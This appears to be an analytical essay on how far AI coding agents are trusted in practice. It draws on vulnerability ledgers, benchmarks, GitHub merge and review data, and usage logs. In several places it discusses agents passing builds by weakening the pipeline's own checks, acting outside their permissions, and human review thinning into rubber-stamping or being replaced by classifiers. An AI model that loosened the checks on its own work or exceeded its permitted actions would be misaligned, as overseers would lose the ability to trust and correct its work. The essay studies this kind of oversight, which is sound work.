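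Google's CodeMender, a commercial product released in preview in July 2026, covers much the same steps. It searches a customer's code for flaws and drafts repairs. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CodeMender checks whether a flaw is real by building an attack and running it in a sandbox that the customer controls. It then leaves the drafted repair for a developer to review, according to *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities* (Tarre, 2026). CodeMender therefore goes as far as the contest did, and a person still decides whether to merge the repair.

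### Where the queue forms

Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws tracks security repairs past that point. The company has used its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, mainly since April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered them. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the running totals.

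| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The largest backlog is in human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in early October, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Less than a month later, there were nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. Anthropic also has many confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report.

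The third queue is at the projects, where maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. In DARPA's contest, a system needed 45 minutes to submit a patch. The flaws were different, and the two weeks include a maintainer's other work, but writing patches faster would leave most of that delay in place.

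Anthropic has responded by moving some of the checking to the maintainers. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service that sends enrolled projects reports that no person has reviewed. By early November, the curl project had assessed 25 of a group of 34 such reports. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor.

This can be consistent with the dashboard's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because that rate covers only what the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates, and includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer would never bother to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and a maintainer had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

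### 217 fixes or 629

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and has been the ledger's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the rest of the count consisted of 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but not marked fixed and 193 not yet reported.

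The dashboard's figure of 629 is nearly three times as high. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Some of the 4,866 must therefore have been patched already. The trends differ even more. Garrity's own September review gave the dashboard's total as 421, so it rose by 208 in the two months when the ledger's rose by 15. VulnCheck is right that fixes lag far behind findings, but the claim that they have stalled depends on using the count that grew more slowly.

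Neither number measures Claude's performance, because a flaw can remain unpatched when no reviewer has looked at it, the report is waiting to be sent, or the maintainer is busy or disagrees that it matters. The ledger doesn't record who wrote the patches, so it can't show how well an agent would have written them. A released patch also doesn't mean that users have installed it.

Anthropic reported in its May update that companies had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing their own code. The product used a weaker model than the one behind most of the open-source work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the stronger model. Anthropic's explanation is that companies can patch their own code directly, whereas open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. These figures come from the seller,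 which does not say how many of the patches were correct. Still, companies using the weaker model patched far more flaws than the open-source work did, so the quality of the model cannot explain the difference.

### Tests on a running system

A service can fail without a new flaw in its code, for instance because somebody changed a network setting. Tests of operations work therefore give the agent a running system to look after. AIOpsLab, started by researchers at Microsoft, runs a small cloud application, sends it artificial traffic and then breaks something. The agent can read logs, performance measurements and traces of individual requests, and can run commands. AIOpsLab separately scores noticing that something is wrong, locating the fault, explaining its cause and restoring the service. To score restoration, it checks whether the system is healthy again, so the agent may use any remedy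 that works.

ITBench, from IBM, includes similar outages and adds checks on security rules and on the cost of cloud services. In DevOps-Gym, a newer benchmark that focuses more on code, agents repair builds and their configuration, monitor a running program for faults, resolve issues and write tests.

Between them these benchmarks cover the stages before and after a release, but not the release itself.

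| Step | What existing tests measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Whether the agent gets a broken build working | Whether it did so by weakening a required check |
| Merge | Whether a maintainer would accept the agent's patch | Whether an agent can judge when to merge |
| Staged release | Nothing directly | When to continue, wait or stop |
| Outage | Whether the agent finds the cause and restores service | Whom it should have asked first |
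| Rollback | At most, one possible remedy for an outage | Whether undoing a release was the right decision |

Barnes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. They knew of AIOpsLab and ITBench, but of no standard environment for delivery pipelines that includes approval gates, limits on what the agent may do, changes to the pipeline's own rules, and human overrides.

A test of rollback would be harder to build than a test of repair. Suppose error rates rise slightly an hour after the invoice patch reaches its first machine. The patch may be at fault, or a customer may be sending malformed orders. An agent that rolled back every time would never leave a bad release running, but it would also undo many good ones. The test would need both kinds of release, realistic noise in the measurements, and an agreed penalty for each mistake. Companies weigh these mistakes differently, so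 a bank and a photo-sharing service could reasonably disagree about whether the same agent did well.

### Four measures for a delivery pipeline

Engineers already measure pipelines by how long builds take, how often they deploy and how often a deployment fails. Barnes and colleagues object that these measures suit automation that follows fixed rules. An agent might repair a build and lower the failure rate while making more work for reviewers or causing a series of rollbacks. They propose that tests report four things separately:

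- *Repair success:* the share of failures resolved, and the time taken within a fixed budget.
- *Governance impact:* how many rounds a pull request goes through, and how often a person steps in or overrules the agent.
- *Stability and regression:* how often the same fault returns, and how many new ones the agent causes.
- *Policy adherence:* how often the agent does something outside its permitted actions, above all to the pipeline's own rules.

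An invented comparison shows why they want the measures kept apart. Two agents each receive the same 100 failed builds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Builds repaired | 80 | 70 |
| Repairs overruled by a person | 20 | 4 |
| New faults caused | 9 | 2 |
| Actions outside its permissions | 3 | 0 |

A benchmark that scored only repairs would rank A first, but most teams would prefer B. A team planning to remove the human reviewer would have no good reason to choose A.

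The AI Cyber Challenge provided the first of these measures through its fixed budgets and recorded times, and some of the third through its functional tests. It could not provide the second, the override rate, because no people were there to overrule anything. Barnes and colleagues have not tried the full set on an agent, and two of the measures would need care. A low override rate might mean that the agent is good or that its reviewers have stopped reading its patches. One way to tell would be to slip in some known bad patches and count how many the reviewers catch.

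Serious policy breaches should be rare, so measuring their rate takes a large sample. Agent B had no breaches in 100 builds, but at 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100. At that rate, a company that gave it 1,000 failed builds a month could see about 30 breaches a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 builds with no breaches, all set up to give the agent a real opportunity to break the rules.

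## Public and company code records: what gets merged, reviewed and released

GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects, keeps a public record of each pull request there, including who opened it, who commented and whether anyone merged it. Researchers can use these records to study what happens to agents' patches in real projects without building a test environment, and the records cover far more patches than any benchmark. But the agents' tasks and reviewers differed, so a difference between two agents in the records may have little to do with how good they are.

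### How researchers identify an agent's pull request

GitHub does not reliably mark which pull requests an agent wrote, so researchers look for traces that agents leave. Li and colleagues used the traces of five agents to build AIDev, the dataset behind much of this research. Devin opens pull requests from its own account. Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent put their changes on a *branch* (a separate line of development) whose name starts with `codex/`, `cursor/` or `copilot/`. Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

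An agent that works on a developer's own machine, under the developer's name, may leave none of these traces. A developer can switch off the co-author line, and a project can lose it by squashing a series of changes into one. Private projects don't appear at all. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used internal usage data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to measure how many users the public traces miss. Public traces identified only 24.2% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025, even though that agent is among the easiest to trace.

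When researchers search for agents' work, they can miss some of it and count it as human. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, searched AIDev's sample of about 6,600 supposedly human pull requests for the names of bots and agents. After reading the matches, they removed 1,044 pull requests, nearly one in six of the sample. Such errors make agents and people look more alike than they are.

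### What AIDev shows about merging

The first version of AIDev holds 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 projects, collected up to 22 June 2025. Codex, then five weeks old, wrote 90% of them. Li and colleagues analysed the 7,122 pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and compared them with human pull requests from the same projects.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, of those decided | Median time to merge |
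|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 6,600 | 76.8% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
| Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 75% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 54% | 17.2 hours |

The published merge rates count every pull request, including those still open, which made up about 30% of Copilot's and 7% of people's. Excluding open pull requests, as in the "decided" column, moves Copilot from last place to just above Devin and puts Cursor close to Codex. People's merge rate is still higher than every agent's, by 7 to 32 points before rounding.

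Agents did better on documentation. Maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of those written by people. Li and colleagues suggest that such changes suit language models and carry little risk for the project.

The agents were also fast. Copilot finished half its jobs within 13 minutes and three quarters within 18.5, measured from when the pull request was opened to when the agent stopped work. But its accepted pull requests took a median of 17 hours to merge, so most of that time was spent waiting for people or making revisions they asked for. Accepted Codex pull requests took 18 minutes to merge, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers were confident in the code or had barely looked at it.

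A later version, *AIDev* (2026), has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. Its data end on 1 August 2025, as *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) notes, so most follow-up studies from 2026 describe the agents of mid-2025. Many of these studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of these pull requests and Claude Code wrote 459, so averages across all agents in the subset largely reflect Codex.

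The follow-ups broadly confirm the gap between agents and people. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), maintainers had merged 61% of 11,048 decided agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes the most informative comparison, by Watanabe and colleagues, in which Claude Code's pull requests had a lower merge rate than human ones from the same developers and projects. Better-connected developers or more lenient projects therefore can't explain the difference, but developers may have given the agent different work.

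*Reviewing Beyond the Change* also describes two studies of why agents' pull requests fail. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed their builds or tests. Among rejections with review comments, Hindi and colleagues found mainly functional faults, but most rejections had no comments on the code. A rejection is weak evidence of a bad patch, since reviewers may never have read many of these patches.

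### Agents that edit the pipeline's own files

Some agent pull requests change the files that define a project's automatic checks, so merging one can change how the project checks later code. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 8,031 agent pull requests that touched a common type of configuration file, drawn from 1,605 projects. Files for continuous integration and deployment made up 3.25% of the agents' changes, ranging from 2.01% for Codex to 4.83% for Devin.

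Projects merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed pipeline configuration files and 71.8% of the others. Copilot's merge rate, however, was almost 16 percentage points higher when it edited the pipeline. In 99,930 automatic runs, pipeline changes succeeded about as often (75.6%) as other changes (74.9%), and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

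A successful run is reasonable evidence for an ordinary patch, because the patch has to pass checks that somebody else set. But a patch that edits the checks can succeed by making them easier. Judging these edits would require comparing what the checks required before and after.

### Why merge rates mislead

A merge rate measures a decision, so it depends on who decides. A developer who asks an agent for a change to her own project can merge it herself if she likes the result. A stranger who receives the same patch without asking for it has less reason to want it. In a hypothetical case, users might merge 90% of an agent's pull requests in their own projects, while strangers merge 40%.

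| Agent and where it works | Own projects | Strangers' projects | Overall merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, mostly in users' own projects | 810 of 900 merged | 40 of 100 merged | 85% |
| Agent A, mostly in strangers' projects | 90 of 100 merged | 360 of 900 merged | 45% |
| Agent B, mostly in strangers' projects | 95 of 100 merged | 450 of 900 merged | 54.5% |

Agent A's merge rate falls from 85% to 45%, though its patches are no worse. Agent B has a higher rate than A in both settings, but anyone comparing B's 54.5% with A's 85% would pick A.

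Self-merging may well raise published merge rates. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks agents' public activity, reports a merge rate of 91.5% for Claude Code in mid-2026, against 52.5% in AIDev a year earlier. Better models probably account for part of the rise, but AIDev's figure comes from popular projects and includes undecided pull requests, whereas Amplifying's covers a "settled" period. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with a low review rate suggests self-merging rather than human approval. In its sample of merged pull requests, only a third of Claude Code's had a human reviewer. Cursor had a lower merge rate, 66.4%, but people had reviewed 87.5% of its merged pull requests.

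### How often a person reviews

Amplifying's sample covers 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, in projects that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 62%. Figures for individual agents are even less certain because the sample is split among six of them.

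Larger studies give both much lower and much higher figures, mostly because they look at different projects.

| Pull requests studied | Period | Share with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying: 230 merged agent requests | May–June 2026 | 56% |
| Duma and colleagues: 33,596 agent requests, merged or not | Up to August 2025 | 16% |
| The 9,616 of these in projects with human requests to compare | Up to August 2025 | 30% |
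| Bodkin and colleagues: merged requests with traces of AI, in AI projects | October 2025–June 2026 | Roughly 72% |
| Bodkin and colleagues: accounts that merge requests in bulk | October 2025–June 2026 | Under 30% |

Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests received no review from people or AI. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers. The researchers stress that people's pull requests were more likely to get human-only review. But their counts also show that people took part in reviewing similar shares of both in the projects where the two could be compared, 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. In those projects, agents' pull requests also received more AI review.

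In those shared projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues call this steering. A person may ask an agent to fix something after reading the code carefully, or only after seeing that a test failed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports the highest review rates. It covers 2,135 open-source AI projects from 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. A person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared when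 the results were weighted by contributor. The gap may therefore be due more to which contributors used AI most, or which projects they worked in, than to AI use itself.

Human review fell most clearly among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, from about half of their work in early 2024 to less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the later figure was 40%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone, so some may run older kinds of automation, such as programs that update software components.

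They also found that by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% on the others. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers had more to read. If AI also makes code wordier, equally careful reviewers would leave fewer comments per line, so the fall probably exaggerates the loss of attention.

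### What a recorded review proves

A recorded review shows that someone's account submitted it, but not that the person read, ran or understood the code. One reviewer might notice that all the tests for the five-hour invoice patch use January dates, while another might look at the patch only briefly between meetings. If both approve without commenting, GitHub stores the same approval for each.

A missing review is also weak evidence that nobody checked the code. A developer may read an agent's patch closely in the agent's own window, ask for corrections and then merge it without submitting a review. Whether a developer's review counts depends on whose account the agent uses. Copilot opens pull requests from a separate account, so the developer who requested one can count as an outside reviewer. If an agent works under the developer's name, the developer is the author, and Amplifying's definition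 excludes any review by the author.

Review rates are most useful for following change within one organization whose rules and habits stay roughly the same. A company's internal records also cover the private code that public datasets miss.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests that the company's own labels attributed to AI rose from almost zero to about 90%.

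Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because developers adopted AI in different months, He and colleagues could estimate its effect by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimate that AI raised output by about 12% on adoption, and to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as developers used the tools more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It might come from better models or AI reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI.

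The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pull requests, even if they knew their employer was counting them. He et al. found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so reviewers had about twice as many each to handle, on average.

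| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comments | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment per reviewer roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Pull requests labelled as AI work drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, so people were not skipping AI-written work in particular.

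Quality did not visibly suffer. The number of pull requests that *reverted* (undid) an earlier change rose 1.4-fold per developer, but all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. That share should have risen if thinner review had let through many more changes that immediately broke things.

Reverts capture only some of the damage, however. A developer who finds the wrong invoice dates in July will probably write a new fix instead of reverting the March patch. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at this company, faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new code. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but that window is too short to catch a fault merged in March and found in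 July. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower harm remains possible.

Research on later corrections could help settle this. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes a method for finding the fixes that follow an agent's merged pull request and comparing their frequency with a human baseline. It also summarizes work by Rahman and Shihab, who tracked how long code survives. They found that developers changed agents' code less often than people's, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code corrected faults.

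### From code to releases

The data from He and colleagues end at the merge. Demirer and colleagues counted *releases*, the numbered versions that a project publishes for its users. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents that return a finished pull request. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same year would have been unreliable, because many of those developers may have been using AI without leaving a trace.

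The gains are smaller at stages further removed from writing code. A *commit* is a saved bundle of related changes. The figures are increases measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

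The three rows add up to the study's best-known result, a rise of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. Autonomous agents contribute nothing to the 30% because Demirer and colleagues counted only what these agents produce themselves, and the agents cannot publish a release. With autocomplete and supervised agents alone, commits rise by about 145% and releases by 30%. That gap is still large, but it does not measure how much of an autonomous agent's work reaches users.

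Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by *weak links*. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, for example in reviewing code or deciding what to ship. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and human effort stays the same, their model multiplies the next stage's output by

G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output, and σ measures how easily more of it can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts a factor of

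(0.75 / 3.28³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

for the number of files touched, a gain of 54%. The measured gain was 51%. Feeding each result into the next stage gives about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by no more than 59%.

If this is right, better patches alone will do little for what users receive until review, testing and release also speed up. At the company He and colleagues studied, for example, merges kept pace with the new code because reviewers wrote less and AI reviewed more. But the model's good fit doesn't show that human effort is the cause, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five later stages to match, and another cause that shrank the gain at each stage could produce a similar curve. For supervised agents, the model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits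 and pull requests than developers had, presumably because these agents help with more than writing lines of code.

### Other explanations for the gap

Release practices could explain part of the gap. If the developers of a billing product with monthly releases merged twice as many patches, it would still have twelve releases a year, each containing more changes. A web service that deploys every merge may never publish a numbered version on GitHub. In both cases, customers would get more new code, but the release count would stay the same.

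The commit and release estimates also cover different sets of developers. Demirer and colleagues measured each person's change against the previous eleven weeks, so they had to drop anyone who had made no release in that time. Of 41,139 Codex users in the commit analysis, only 3,033 remained in the release analysis. People who publish releases are probably more active than average, and supervised agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers but by 217% among the least active. Demirer and colleagues report that the gain is smaller for releases than for commits at different levels of activity, so the change in sample is unlikely to explain all of the drop. The release estimate also varies by tool. The pooled increase was 20%, but it was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted Codex.

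Wordier AI code would inflate line counts but should not affect the number of commits. The average commit did not get smaller, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into more commits. Enthusiasm at the time of adoption seems to be a minor factor, because people who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made only 23% more commits in the long run. Delay is harder to rule out, because the effect on releases grew gradually over the 30 weeks and later data may show a larger effect.

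App store data, which do not depend on GitHub's release count, show that more software was reaching the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spread of coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, while Google's Android store recovered modestly from a long decline. Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not grow, and the share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings at three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give.

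## Usage logs: how long agents run and how often people step in

GitHub's records begin when a patch leaves the developer's machine. Before that point, companies that sell coding agents log how long the agent runs, which actions the user approves and when the user interrupts. Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the 45-second median turn, uses logs of interactive Claude Code sessions and of single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

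### Most runs are short

The median Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users, who had doubled the user base by mid-February, brought different work, and that others went back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined jobs. If so, the figure depends on who is using the product as well as on how much they trust it.

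Two later datasets show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses company records from spring 2026.

| Claude Code use | Median run | One run in a thousand exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all interactive use, January 2026 | 45 seconds | 45 minutes |
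| Baumann and colleagues: open-source developers, to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research: companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish measures runs in whole minutes and adds one minute to each, so its median is the lowest value the method can produce. Its 94-minute figure includes time when the agent was idle. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for continuous integration to finish, and another did little except check on something every ten minutes.

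All three datasets describe the same product. For OpenAI's Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up the time that all of a user's agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours for employees at the 99th percentile, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

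### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Claude Code users could replace the default approval requests with full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. This suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention.

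Anthropic's explanation is that people object at a different moment. Suppose the agent is fixing the invoice date and is about to rewrite the whole billing module. A developer who approves each action refuses the request, and the log shows no interruption. If the developer has turned off approval requests, they have to stop the agent while it is working, which the log records as an interruption.

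This is surely part of the answer, but it would have to be a very strong effect to be all of it. If experience changed only the share of auto-approved sessions, and both kinds of session had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% for new users

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9% for experienced users

A gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in. People who dislike working this way may quit before reaching 750 sessions.

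Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing, committing or deploying the code.

Counting interruptions also misses most of the corrections people make. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished, by correcting or rejecting the work or reporting that it had failed. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and presents this as a way the model limits its own autonomy. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their open-source sessions, where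 Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns.

### A million actions, scored by a model

Anthropic could not follow whole sessions for agents that customers had built themselves, so it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading them, so Claude read each call in context and judged whether a person was involved, whether the action was reversible, and how autonomous and risky it was.

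A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In checks by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person, but it sometimes reported one who was not there, for instance when the agent was processing a message a person had written. The 73% is therefore probably too high as a measure of how often a person was directing the agent, but a customer's staff may also review the work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Visible involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest goals to 67% for the most complex.

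Claude gave one group of similar actions, deploying fixes to production web applications, average scores of 4.8 out of 10 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Small, well-defined jobs such as minor code changes scored 3 to 4 for autonomy, while agents that entered data-science competitions scored above 6. The deployments were therefore rated somewhere between carrying out an instruction and acting independently.

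The 4.8 supports few other conclusions. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another. Anthropic also could not tell real deployments from tests. The scores do not measure how many agents decided on their own that a release should go out.

Judging actions one at a time can also miss their consequences. Deploying the five-hour invoice patch might count as reversible because a rollback restores the old code, even though the billing system may already have emailed several hundred wrong invoices that can't be recalled.

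### Are users holding agents back?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the steady growth of the longest turns and data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved over the same months, so these figures would look much the same if staff had always given Claude exactly as much freedom as it could use.

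The steady growth is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because Jellyfish later saw something like a jump when a new model came out. The longest runs with Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90. The longest runs with Opus 4.6 had lasted 70 to 100 minutes.

Running time is a poor measure of difficulty. Johnston and colleagues tried to measure difficulty directly by having a model estimate, from users' requests to Codex, how long an experienced person would need for each task.

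| Individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more of human work | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

Users became more ambitious. Some of the rise may come from heavier use, since anyone who sends more requests is more likely to send a big one. The estimates also describe what users asked for, which Codex may have failed to do or needed help with.

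The best evidence against the overhang comes from the open-source sessions. Users had to correct the agent after nearly half of their prompts, so leaving it alone for longer would often have let it go further in the wrong direction. Only 59% of the code agents wrote in those sessions made it into a commit. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per thousand lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Some of the corrections may be due to vague requests, and developers who publish their sessions are not typical users. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that agents in general were ready for much more freedom.

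Logs of interactive sessions also exclude agents that a script starts with nobody present. Anthropic calls these a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably the most autonomous. The logs miss any later review of the pull request, and they don't distinguish a developer who watches the session and sees nothing wrong from one who is away. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

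Counting decisions may be more informative than counting minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and classified them by who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, about five for novices and twelve for experts. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% in seven months. So agents were moving into the later steps of the job, though people still mostly chose the goal.

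### From human approval to a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve the prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone cannot establish that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Other evidence supports Anthropic's reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In the survey by Wu and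 colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who check an agent's code closely evidently don't always check its actions as closely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, so users were not asked to approve actions.

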